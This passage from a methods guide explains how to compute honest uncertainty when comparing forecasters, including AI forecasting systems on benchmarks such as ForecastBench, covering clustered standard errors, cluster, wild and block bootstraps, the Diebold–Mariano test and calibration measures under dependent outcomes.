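|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.05, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0014 |
| Interest rates | 0.02, 0.01 | −0.01, −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| Court case | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
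| Total | | | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.0028 |

Dividing the totals by 6² = 36 gives a clustered variance of 0.00015 and an ordinary variance of 0.00008. The standard errors are 0.0122 and 0.0088, respectively.

The clustered figure is larger because squaring a sum of deviations also adds the products of deviations on different questions. In the outbreak cluster, these products add 0.0022 to the 0.0014 from the separate squares. If two forecasters' disagreements offset one another within a cluster, some products are negative, and the clustered standard error can be smaller than the ordinary one. The formula leaves out all products between clusters because it assumes that different clusters are independent.

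Both estimates tend to be too small because they measure deviations from the sample's own average. The usual correction multiplies the clustered variance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of clusters, and the ordinary variance by n/(n − 1). This raises the clustered standard error to 0.0150 and the ordinary one to 0.0097, giving B's lead t values of 2.0 and 3.1 respectively. The clustered test has two degrees of freedom (K − 1) and gives a p-value of 0.18, while the ordinary test has five (n − 1) and gives 0.03.

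When all clusters are the same size, the corrected formula is equivalent to a t-test on the cluster averages. For the earlier example of 200 questions in 20 clusters of ten, it gives a standard error of 0.0118, the same as applying a design effect of 2.8. The clustered formula also works when clusters differ in size and some pairs of questions are more strongly correlated than others.

### From economics to AI evaluation

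MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe clustered standard errors as routine in much of economics. Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, recommended them for language model tests in 2024. Miller treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger population, and points out that many tests draw them in groups. The guide compares the two standard errors on three such tests, using results from Anthropic's models:

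| Test | What the questions in a cluster share | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but accounting for this clustering triples the standard error on DROP and barely changes it on RACE-H. An analyst therefore can't tell from the type of cluster how large the correction will be. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow, and advised researchers to report the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

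The design of these tests determines the clusters, but a forecasting organiser has to work out which questions share a driver before using the same formula.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters. The library's built-in tests for comparing two models treat each item as independent, so an analyst comparing forecasters would need to apply the cluster function to the paired differences between the forecasters' scores.

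### The cluster bootstrap

The *cluster bootstrap* changes the ordinary bootstrap in one respect, which is that it draws clusters instead of questions:

1. Draw K clusters at random from the K in the data, with replacement.
2. Include every question in each drawn cluster, with both forecasters' scores. If a cluster comes up twice, include all its questions twice.
3. Recalculate the average difference, along with any adjustment that depends on the data.
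4. Repeat thousands of times. The standard deviation of the averages estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval.

All 15 mpox questions now enter a resample together or not at all. If clusters differ in size, the number of questions varies between resamples, so step 3 must divide by that resample's number of questions.

Forecasting studies often resample individual questions rather than groups of related ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, follows Karger and colleagues in drawing questions one at a time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tests models trained with different scoring rules as rewards. It also draws individual questions, keeping all five of a model's forecasts for each. This accounts for randomness in the model's answers but not for events that affect several questions.

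That omission matters more for some of its results than for others. Training with the log score improved the Brier score by 0.0207, with a 95% interval of 0.0116 to 0.0304. That improvement would remain significant with an extra design effect of up to about 4.8. Training with a reward called Beta(8,8) improved the Brier score by 0.0130, with an interval of 0.0013 to 0.0258, and an extra design effect of only 1.1 would make that improvement non-significant.

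In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) resamples the same ForecastBench data in two ways. To test one feature of a forecasting agent, Murphy draws questions and keeps all of each question's resolution dates together. To compare the agent with other systems, Murphy draws single outcomes, although the 200 dataset questions have 591 outcomes. If score differences at 7, 30 and 90 days are as correlated as share-price outcomes under random daily changes, the design effect is about 1.6.

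The agent's overall lead over a baseline of market prices and past frequencies has a p-value below 0.01, so its tipping point is at least 1.7. The repeated dates alone would therefore probably not overturn the lead, but drivers shared by different questions still could.

### Re-estimating question difficulty in every draw

When two forecasters answer the same questions, any adjustment for question difficulty cancels out of the paired difference in their scores. It matters when forecasters answer different questions, as ForecastBench's superforecasters and newer AI systems did.

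Suppose people and an older model answered one round of questions, and the older model and a new model answered a later round. The older model scored 0.02 worse than people in the first round, so an analyst estimates what people would have scored on each later question by subtracting 0.02 from the older model's score. If the 0.02 and the new model's lead over the older one are independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.010, the new model's estimated lead over people has a standard error of √(0.010² + 0.010²) = 0.014.

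A bootstrap that draws only later questions and keeps the 0.02 fixed would give 0.010. To include the missing uncertainty, the analyst must draw clusters from both rounds and re-estimate the difficulties in every draw. If a driver affects questions in both rounds, those questions belong in one cluster.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research proposals, re-estimates its model ratings in this way. The ratings come from a statistical model fitted to 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 groups of six. Comparisons in the same group share background papers and proposals. Resampling whole groups and refitting the ratings each time made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

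### Too few clusters, or very unequal ones

The cluster bootstrap can give intervals that are much too narrow when there are few clusters. For the six questions above, there are only 27 equally likely draws of three clusters. None gives A the lead, and the middle 95% of the averages run from 0 to 0.05. The clustered t-test gives a much wider interval, from −0.035 to 0.095, because its critical value is 4.30 with two degrees of freedom.

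The clustered standard error has a similar weakness, because it estimates the variation between clusters from the few available. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the common rule that 50 clusters are enough. Inference can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 very different ones. In simulations they cite, one of the 201 clusters held half the observations, and a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one almost 50% of the time.

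The simplest remedy is to use a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Its 95% critical value is 2.09 for 20 clusters and 2.78 for five, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. If clusters are very unequal, K − 1 may still be too many degrees of freedom, and several methods estimate a lower number from the data.

The *cluster jackknife* gives a more cautious standard error by leaving out one cluster at a time. In the example, B's lead falls from 0.030 to 0.010 without the outbreak questions, so most of the lead comes from one outbreak. The lead rises to 0.0375 without the interest-rate questions and to 0.036 without the court case. With K clusters, the variance is (K − 1)/K times the sum of the squared changes in the lead, which gives a standard error of 0.018 instead of 0.015. MacKinnon and colleagues advise researchers to report leave-one-out results, along with the number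 of clusters and their sizes.

They also recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which keeps every cluster in every resample but changes the signs of its results. To test whether two forecasters are equally good:

1. Calculate the t value of the average difference, using the clustered standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On heads, keep all its paired differences. On tails, reverse the sign of every one.
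3. Recalculate the average, its clustered standard error and the t value.
4. Repeat, and take as the p-value the share of resamples with a t value at least as far from zero as the original.

Cluster sizes stay the same in every resample, which helps make this method more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when sizes differ. But K clusters have only 2^K patterns of signs, and reversing every sign gives an equally large t value, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^K. That is 0.03 with six clusters but 0.06 with five, so with five no result can reach the 5% level. For small numbers of clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues suggest multiplying each cluster's results by one of six random values instead of by 1 or −1, which allows far more resamples.

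In the six-question example, reversing the court case's difference changes nothing because it is zero. Four of the eight patterns therefore give a t value as large as the original, so the p-value is 0.5.

These remedies do not solve the problem of rare drivers. Suppose a benchmark covers ten independent outbreaks like the earlier mpox example, in which two forecasters are equally good but one gives every country 30% and the other gives 10%. Each outbreak has a 20% chance of spreading widely, so there is an 11% chance that none does. If none does, the forecaster who said 10% would lead in almost every cluster, and all these tests would show a significant difference, because the sample would contain no widespread outbreak to favour the other forecaster.

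### When there is only one driver

If all the questions depend on one driver, they form a single cluster. Their deviations from the average add up to zero, so the cluster-robust variance is zero whatever the data, and the K/(K − 1) correction divides by zero. The cluster bootstrap draws the same cluster every time, so its resampled averages never vary. No formula can estimate the variation between drivers from one driver's results.

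Splitting the cluster by country or date would give a standard error that reflects only the variation within that one outbreak. To estimate how the forecasters would compare in a different outbreak, an analyst needs data on other outbreaks or an explicit assumption, such as the 20% chance of wide spread in the earlier model.

A simulation can supply the alternative outcomes that real history doesn't. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) has models forecast events in simulated worlds, and can run each world forward repeatedly with different random events. It computes one interval by resampling these alternative futures and recalculating the scores each time, keeping the set of models fixed. A separate interval comes from resampling the models without recalculating their scores. According to the paper, the two do not combine into one joint interval.

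### Two-way clustering by event and date

When groups cross, as they do for share-price questions linked both by company and by date, *two-way clustering* combines three cluster-robust variances:

variance = V(event) + V(date) − V(event and date).

The last term uses clusters of questions that share both an event and a date. The first two terms both count those questions, so the formula subtracts them once. If the three standard errors are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.008, the combined standard error is √(0.000100 + 0.000144 − 0.000064) = 0.0134, larger than either one-way figure. The subtraction can occasionally produce a negative variance, and one cautious solution is to leave out the last term, which gives 0.0156 here.

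Two-way clustering needs enough clusters in both directions. MacKinnon and colleagues base the degrees of freedom on whichever direction has fewer clusters. A single ForecastBench round has at most eight resolution dates, which leaves at most seven degrees of freedom even if the round covers hundreds of events.

The formula also treats two questions as independent if they share neither an event nor a date. Apple's share price after 30 days and Microsoft's after 90 days would count as independent, although both depend on how the market moves in the first 30 days. Resampling stretches of time accounts for this overlap.

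When results are linked in more than one way, some researchers run a separate analysis for each. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied whether a model that gives the same answer repeatedly is more likely to be right. Fifty-three students ran overlapping sets of test questions, so the results are linked both by student and by question. On a set of science questions, the correlation between agreement and correctness was lower for GPT-4.1 than for a smaller model, by 0.18 (interval 0.03 to 0.31) when Ding resampled students and by 0.15 (interval 0.03 to 0.27) when Ding resampled questions.

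The similar results suggest that neither kind of link alone explains the finding. But neither interval fully includes the uncertainty from both kinds, so a combined interval could be wider.

### Event clusters in a large forecasting study

Tiwari and colleagues applied event clustering to thousands of questions. They tested whether combining forecasts from four language models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model beat the existing forecast after recalibration. They resampled the events with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the questions about an event together, and used the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

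| | Development set | Locked test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,974 | 1,173 |
| Clusters | 4,119 | 947 |
| Improvement in Brier score | 0.00254 | 0.00227 |
| 95% interval | 0.00136 to 0.00371 | −0.00040 to 0.00494 |

The improvement in the development set is more than four times its standard error of 0.00060. The locked test used later questions about different events, which the researchers set aside while choosing their method. The improvement there was almost as large, but its interval includes zero.

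The researchers calculate that a test with 80% power would need about 1,800 clusters, nearly twice the 947 they had. If the true improvement is 0.00254, their test had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. The locked result therefore neither confirms the improvement nor counts strongly against it.

Clusters this small still miss drivers shared between events, which can produce many false positives. MacKinnon and colleagues repeatedly added a randomly generated, meaningless policy to data on the employment of 1.5 million US teenagers. A valid test would find a significant effect about 5% of the time. Tests that treated the teenagers as independent found one 61% to 62% of the time. Clustering by each combination of state and year reduced this to 31% to 32%, and clustering by state alone, which puts all of a state's years in one cluster, reduced it to 8% to 10%.

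Tiwari and colleagues' development result has a tipping point of 4.7. If their clusters came in groups of 100 that shared a broader driver, a correlation of 0.04 between clusters in the same group would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. That correlation would be plausible if the combined forecast leaned in the same direction on many related events, but less plausible if its corrections varied in direction.

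The study reports the improvement for each of the nine sources its questions came from, which allows a rough check with broader groups. Treating each source as a cluster gives a standard error of about 0.0010 and, with eight degrees of freedom, an interval of roughly 0.0002 to 0.0048. The improvement is still significant, but barely.

Nine very unequal clusters are too few for a reliable test, and much of the variation reflects lasting differences between sources. Polymarket supplied 38% of the questions, but the improvement on them was only 0.0004. The wider interval is more relevant to how the method would perform on a new source than to how it would perform on new events from the same nine sources. Its calculation also treats Polymarket and Manifold, another prediction market, as independent, even though one election could decide questions on both.

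## Block bootstraps for forecasts that overlap in time

Clustering by event misses dependence between forecasts whose time periods overlap. Suppose one question, asked in late October, is about riots in the Philippines, and another, asked two weeks later, is about German bond yields. They concern different events and use different data series, but if both have a 90-day horizon, their forecast periods mostly overlap, and a war or financial crisis in January could affect both outcomes. A bootstrap that resamples events would draw the two questions independently.

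### How much of the future two rounds share

This timetable follows the 90-day forecasts from eight of ForecastBench's scheduled fortnightly rounds:

| Forecasts due | Outcome date | Days shared with the first round | Correlation with the first outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | 24 January 2026 | 90 | 1 |
| 9 November | 7 February | 76 | 0.64 |
| 23 November | 21 February | 62 | 0.48 |
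| 7 December | 7 March | 48 | 0.36 |
| 21 December | 21 March | 34 | 0.25 |
| 4 January 2026 | 4 April | 20 | 0.14 |
| 18 January | 18 April | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1 February | 2 May | 0 | 0 |

The last column is for a question on whether one company's share price will rise, assuming, as before, that daily changes are random. The correlation is then (2/π) × arcsin(shared days ÷ 90). The eighth round is the first with no overlap, so a block of time for 90-day forecasts should contain about seven rounds.

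If two forecasters disagree about this share price by the same amount and in the same direction in 33 consecutive rounds, the design effect is 4.5, and the 33 rounds provide as much information as about seven independent ones. For a whole benchmark, the correlation between rounds can be much weaker because disagreements on different questions partly cancel. The overlap shows how far apart two rounds can be and still share news, but not how strongly their score differences are correlated.

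Longer horizons need longer blocks:

| Horizon | Rounds per block | Blocks in 33 consecutive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | 33 |
| 30 days | 3 | 11 |
| 90 days | 7 | 4.7 |
| 180 days | 13 | 2.5 |
| 365 days | 27 | 1.2 |

An analysis that mixes horizons needs blocks long enough for the longest horizon. Murphy tests a forecasting agent on the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025, at horizons of up to 90 days. The agent beat a baseline of market prices and past frequencies by 2.8 points on the Brier Index in the first round and 4.1 in the second. The second result is only partly independent of the first, because the two rounds' 90-day forecast windows overlap by 76 days and their 400 questions include only 355 distinct ones.

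### The actual spacing of ForecastBench rounds

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, announced a round for 9 November 2025 and one every two weeks after that. The published record has gaps. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, uses the 29 processed rounds from 21 July 2024 to 24 May 2026, which were 24 days apart on average. A strict fortnightly schedule would have produced 49 rounds over that period.

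An analyst should define blocks by date rather than by number of rounds. Seven consecutive published rounds could cover far more than 98 days, and a 98-day block might contain only four rounds.

Dominus counted 33 published rounds by 11 August 2026. They cover about two years, which gives more independent evidence than the 15 months that 33 consecutive rounds would have covered. By that date, 90-day forecasts had come due for rounds up to mid-May 2026, enough for about seven blocks of 98 days. One-year forecasts had come due only for rounds up to early August 2025, enough for barely more than one block.

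### Resampling blocks of rounds

Hans Künsch introduced the *moving-block bootstrap* in 1989. To apply it to two forecasters with 33 evenly spaced rounds and blocks of seven:

1. Put the rounds in date order. Rounds 1 to 7 form one possible block, rounds 2 to 8 another, and so on up to rounds 27 to 33, which makes 27 possible blocks.
2. Draw five blocks at random with replacement and join them. This gives 35 rounds, so drop the last two.
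3. Keep every question in each drawn round and recalculate the average paired difference.
4. Repeat thousands of times, as in the cluster bootstrap.

A block bootstrap usually draws questions from neighbouring rounds together. If some rounds are missing, the analyst instead draws 98-day stretches of the calendar, leaves the gaps empty, and divides by the number of questions drawn.

The method gives less weight to the two ends of the record, because round 1 appears in only one possible block while a round in the middle appears in seven. The *stationary bootstrap*, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano published in 1994, avoids this. It starts at a random round, and at each step it either continues to the next round or jumps to a random one. After the last round, it continues from the first. With a jump probability of 1/7, the average block length is seven, although one block in seven contains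 a single round.

The stationary bootstrap mixes block lengths, so its results are less sensitive to the length the analyst chooses. But its short blocks still separate dependent rounds, and it joins the last round to the first, which puts unrelated periods side by side. Neither method increases the number of independent periods in the record.

### Choosing the block length

Short blocks separate rounds that share the same future. Long blocks keep them together but leave so few separate stretches of time that the resamples are all alike. The share-price example shows both problems. For 33 consecutive rounds of 90-day forecasts, this is roughly what the moving-block bootstrap would give on average:

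| Block length (rounds) | Estimated standard error, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 14 | 60% |

Even blocks of seven give a standard error that is more than a quarter too small. Replacing the usual critical value of 1.96 with 2.78, the t value for five blocks, widens the interval by 42% and roughly makes up for the average shortfall. But with so few blocks, the estimated standard error will be far too low in some samples and too high in others.

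Statisticians have developed rules for choosing the block length from the data. Politis and Halbert White published a widely used one in 2004, based on an estimate of how quickly the correlation between observations fades. The best length grows only with the cube root of the number of observations, so the rules suit long series better than short ones. With 33 rounds, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.17, so a rule could easily fail to detect the correlations of 0.25 and 0.14 in the timetable and produce blocks that are too short. For a benchmark with known horizons, the overlap is a better minimum block length.

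A *sensitivity plot* shows how block length affects the 95% interval for the score difference. Block length is on the horizontal axis, the interval is on the vertical axis, and a line marks the length of the overlap. If the interval widens up to that line and then levels off, the blocks probably capture most of the dependence. If it narrows again at long block lengths, as in the table, the likely reason is that too few blocks remain. An analyst who reported only the 14-round result could mistake its narrower interval for greater certainty.

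### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists often compare two forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It uses the same paired differences but replaces resampling with a formula. Let d̄ₜ be the average difference in round t, and γₖ the covariance between the averages of rounds that are k apart. For R rounds, the variance of the overall average is approximately

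(1/R) × [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₆)].

The sum stops at six because 90-day forecasts made seven rounds apart don't overlap. The test statistic is the overall average divided by the square root of this variance. An ordinary t-test on the rounds uses only γ₀.

In a hypothetical comparison, one forecaster leads another by an average of 0.010 over 33 rounds, and the round averages have a standard deviation of 0.020. The ordinary standard error is 0.0035, so the t value is 2.9. If the rounds are correlated as in the timetable, the true standard error is 0.0074 and the t value is 1.3, so the lead is not significant.

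Adding the estimated covariances at full weight can produce a negative variance. Whitney Newey and Kenneth West solved this in 1987 by giving less weight to more distant pairs, for example 1 − k/7 for rounds k apart. A moving-block bootstrap with blocks of seven has almost the same effect, because distant rounds fall in the same block less often, so similar results from the two methods are not independent confirmation. Both tend to understate the variance when there are few rounds. A later correction by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold would reduce the t value of the original test by about 20% for 33 rounds and a seven-round horizon.

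The formula needs regularly spaced rounds. If some are missing, the analyst should pair rounds by the number of days between them, since two consecutive published rounds may not overlap at all.

Vaticinus Research treats rounds as nearly independent when it tests whether newer AI models add more information beyond market prices. Across 25 rounds, it finds that the added information declines slightly, by 0.0040 a year in log-score units, with a 95% interval for the trend from −0.0078 to −0.0017. The preprint reports little correlation between successive rounds once the trend is removed. But with 25 rounds that correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so a true value of 0.3 would be easy to miss. If the correlation were 0.3 and decayed geometrically over longer gaps, the variance would be about 1.9 times as large. The variance would have to be about 3 times as large for the interval to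 reach zero, so the finding of a decline would probably hold. The finding is more sensitive to weighting, because the interval includes zero when each question, rather than each round, gets equal weight.

### When past blocks do not resemble future ones

Block bootstraps and the Diebold–Mariano test both assume that the score differences have roughly the same statistical properties throughout the record. Forecasting benchmarks can break this assumption in several ways.

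The 25 rounds that Vaticinus Research analyses contain 342 configurations, each a combination of a model and a way of prompting it. On average, each configuration appears in fewer than four rounds, so two configurations will rarely share enough rounds to fill even one seven-round block. Combining several generations of a developer's models gives a longer series, but its average describes the developer's past record rather than the current model.

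New models face the same problem. Bastani and colleagues wait 50 days before adding a model to the ForecastBench leaderboard because they found this was long enough to estimate performance reliably. By then the model has taken part in at most four rounds, and none of its 90-day forecasts has come due. Its first ranking depends on events within a single 50-day period.

The number of resolved market questions falls from about 250 a round in 2024–25 to between 40 and 100 in 2026, according to Vaticinus Research. Later rounds have had less time to resolve, so their scores depend more on questions that settle quickly. A resample that draws mostly early rounds therefore has more questions and longer horizons than one that draws mostly late rounds. The analyst can reduce this imbalance by comparing forecasters at one horizon at a time and including a round only when all its questions at that horizon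 are due.

Resampling cannot add rare changes of regime that the record lacks, just as it cannot add rare outbreaks. If the whole record is calm, the bootstrap interval describes only how the forecasters would compare in another calm period.

### Events that cross time blocks

Some questions stay open longer than any reasonable block. One of ForecastBench's market questions asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. If the benchmark repeats it in 2025 and 2027, the two forecasts fall in different blocks but have the same outcome. Resampling by time block would treat them as independent, but clustering by event instead would miss the links between different questions in the same round.

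The two-way formula can combine both kinds of link if its date term covers every pair of questions whose forecast periods overlap. If the time-based standard error is 0.0074, the event-based one is 0.0050, and the one for pairs linked both ways is 0.0030, the combined standard error is

√(0.0074² + 0.0050² − 0.0030²) = 0.0084.

The more cautious version, without the subtraction, gives 0.0089.

An analyst cannot combine time blocks and event clusters simply by drawing blocks and then drawing clusters inside each one, because this splits long events at the block boundaries. If only a few events cross the boundaries, the analyst can lengthen the blocks to contain them. The analyst can also keep each question in only one round, as Yuan and colleagues did, but this removes only exact repeats, not different questions about the same event.

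### Disjoint evaluation periods

When the record contains only one or two blocks, the sound remedy is to collect results from *disjoint* periods, where every forecast from one period has settled before the next begins. The same remedy applies when researchers have used earlier results to train or choose a model, because resampling those results cannot show how the model performs on new events.

For 90-day forecasts, an analyst with 33 consecutive rounds could use only rounds 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29. In the invented comparison, the average of these five has a standard error of 0.0089, compared with a true value of 0.0074 for all 33. Dropping 28 rounds therefore loses little precision, and the analyst can run an ordinary t-test on the five numbers without estimating how overlapping rounds are related. The test still assumes that the periods are independent, and a long war or a repeated question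 could make that assumption false.

Detecting a true lead of 0.010 with 80% power would require about 34 disjoint rounds, which would take nine years with 90-day forecasts. If 7-day forecasts were equally variable, 34 rounds held every two weeks would be enough and would take 16 months. Metaculus' *MiniBench*, a series of automated bot tournaments that each last about two weeks, could provide disjoint periods faster than seasonal tournaments if each set of questions settles before the next begins. But accuracy over a few days may not carry over to forecasts about next year.

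Yuan and colleagues train their model on questions released up to 15 February 2026 that resolved before 1 March, when the validation period begins. Validation questions must resolve before 10 May, when the test period begins. These cutoffs prevent the training data from revealing test outcomes, but they also exclude every 90-day forecast from the validation set. As in Metaculus's 2024 analysis, scheduled resolution dates would make a safer cutoff than actual ones.

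Their test questions come from rounds between 10 May and 5 July, a span of only eight weeks. The separation makes this a fair test on new events, but it covers only one period, so resampling its questions cannot show how much the improvement would vary between seasons.

Recent agent tests cover even less time. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) scores several agents on 229 questions from the 30 August 2026 round that had resolved by 16 September. With only one round, a time-block bootstrap has nothing to resample. ForecastBench's superforecaster benchmark has the same limitation because it comes from one round in July 2024.

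*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses two forecast dates 122 days apart, 1 March and 1 July 2026, so 90-day forecasts from the two dates do not overlap. But some of the March questions have deadlines up to 671 days away, well past July. Even without those questions, two periods can show only whether a result repeats once. A t-test on two period averages has one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7, so only a lead that is almost identical in both periods would be significant.

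## Testing calibration when outcomes are dependent

When two forecasters answer the same questions, pairing their scores removes much of the luck they share. A calibration test compares one forecaster's probabilities directly with what happened, so it can't remove that luck. If a hidden driver makes many events happen together, a well-calibrated forecaster can look badly miscalibrated.

### Measuring calibration

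A *reliability diagram* sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each bin's average forecast against the share of its questions that resolved yes. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means events in that bin happened more often than forecast.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |h_b − f_b|

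Here bin b contains n_b of the N forecasts, f_b is its average forecast, and h_b is the share of its questions that resolved yes. In the earlier example with 100 questions, forecaster C gave 60% to 20 questions, of which 80% resolved yes, and 30% to the other 80, of which 5% did. C's ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.24.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), which trains a model on human forecasts to adjust AI forecasts, defines perfect calibration as a match between forecast probability and observed frequency at every probability. ECE compares only the averages in each bin, so opposite errors within a bin can cancel. For example, Murphy notes that the agent's model tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A diagram that pools the two sets could show better calibration than the model has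 on either set.

The *calibration slope* a and *intercept* b come from fitting the equation

log-odds of a yes = a × (log-odds of the forecast) + b.

Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, events forecast at 90% happen only 75% of the time. The fitted equation can also correct later forecasts, a method called *Platt scaling* or logistic recalibration.

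The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the mean Brier score splits into three parts:

mean Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

- **Calibration error** is the average of (f_b − h_b)², weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.
- **Discrimination** is the weighted average of (h_b − h)², where h is the overall share of yes answers. It is large when some bins resolve mostly yes and others mostly no. Statisticians usually call it resolution, but forecasters also use that word for the settling of a question.
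- **Base-rate uncertainty** is h(1 − h), the score of a forecaster who gives h to every question.

The split is exact if all the forecasts in a bin are equal, as they are for the three forecasters in the earlier example:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.070 |
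| C | 0.058 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.128 |

B and C are equally good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. C scores worse only because of calibration error, which recalibration could remove.

Base-rate uncertainty varies between question sets, so their Brier scores are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events that each have a 50% chance of happening and 50 about events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% events perfectly but has no skill on the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the 5% events but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which is better.

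Calibration matters separately from accuracy when mistakes have serious consequences. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is occasionally wrong with one who is perfectly calibrated but much less accurate. If the first is wrong 1% of the time, its Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.17 for the second. But an investor who stakes everything on the first forecaster's certainties will eventually lose it all, while one who follows the second can use the probabilities to decide how much to hold back.

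### Where the usual tests assume independence

| Measure | Usual test | How the test assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| One bin of a reliability diagram | Standard error of √(f(1 − f) ÷ n) | Counts the n outcomes as separate draws |
| All bins together | Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which adds up the squared gaps, each divided by its variance | Uses the same variance for each bin and treats the bins as independent |
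| ECE | Ordinary bootstrap | Resamples one question at a time |
| Slope and intercept | Logistic regression | Treats each question as separate evidence |
| Brier score of a calibrated forecaster | Simulation from the forecasts | Draws each outcome separately |

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an older analysis of human forecasts, uses the simulation method on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. It finds that even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have a Brier score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the data cannot rule out perfect calibration. If several of the questions depended on the same advance in AI, scores would probably vary more than in the simulation, which would make perfect calibration harder to rule out.

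### Fifty forecasts of 20%

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 50 events, and 20 of them (40%) happen. If the outcomes are independent and the forecasts are right, the share that happen has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) = 0.057. The gap of 0.20 is 3.5 standard errors, which looks like clear miscalibration. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same cluster, the result depends on how the events are grouped:

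| Grouping | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.057 | 3.5 |
| Ten clusters of 5 | 0.076 | 2.6 |
| Two clusters of 25 | 0.136 | 1.5 |
| One cluster of 50 | 0.186 | 1.1 |

If all 50 events share a driver, the design effect is 10.8 and the gap is unremarkable. The same driver may also affect the 10% and 30% bins, so several points above the diagonal may have one cause.

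A stronger driver can make the test almost meaningless. In the earlier mpox model, each country has a 20% chance of reporting a case overall. About 5% of countries report one if the virus is contained, and about 80% do if it spreads. With 50 countries, a perfectly calibrated forecast of 20% for each would fail an ordinary test about 92% of the time.

Dependence can also hide miscalibration. The virus has an 80% chance of staying contained, and if it does, a forecaster who gave every country 5% will look almost perfectly calibrated despite being wrong about the risk.

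### A hundred cardinals and one pope

Mutually exclusive outcomes cause a different problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal on whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

| | 1% for everyone | Favours five front-runners |
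|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers in each bin | 1% in the 1% bin | 20% in the 10% bin, 0% in the 0.5% bin |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The second forecaster is more useful and has a better Brier score, but looks worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues conclude that calibration can penalize useful forecasting.

Exactly one cardinal in 100 becomes pope whoever wins, so the first forecaster's perfect result isn't evidence of anything. The correlation between any two outcomes is −1/99, so the design effect is 1 − 99/99 = 0 and the observed share cannot vary, but the ordinary formula would give that share a standard error of one percentage point.

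The second forecaster, by contrast, cannot look calibrated after one conclave. At most one front-runner can win, so the observed frequency in the 10% bin must be either 0% or 20%. If there is a 50% chance that one of the five wins, the forecasts are right on average, and the points would approach the diagonal over many conclaves. The example is therefore a stronger argument against judging calibration from one event than against calibration itself. An analyst testing calibration should treat each conclave as one cluster.

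### Why small samples exaggerate calibration error

ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps that arise by chance above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore have an ECE above zero in almost any real sample.

If a bin's share of yes answers is roughly normally distributed, the average size of a chance gap is about 0.8 standard errors. For ten bins with equal numbers of questions, spread from 0% to 100%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected ECE of about 1/√N on N independent questions, or 0.10 for 100 questions, 0.05 for 400 and 0.01 for 10,000. The expected ECE is lower if there are fewer bins or if most forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, where outcomes vary less.

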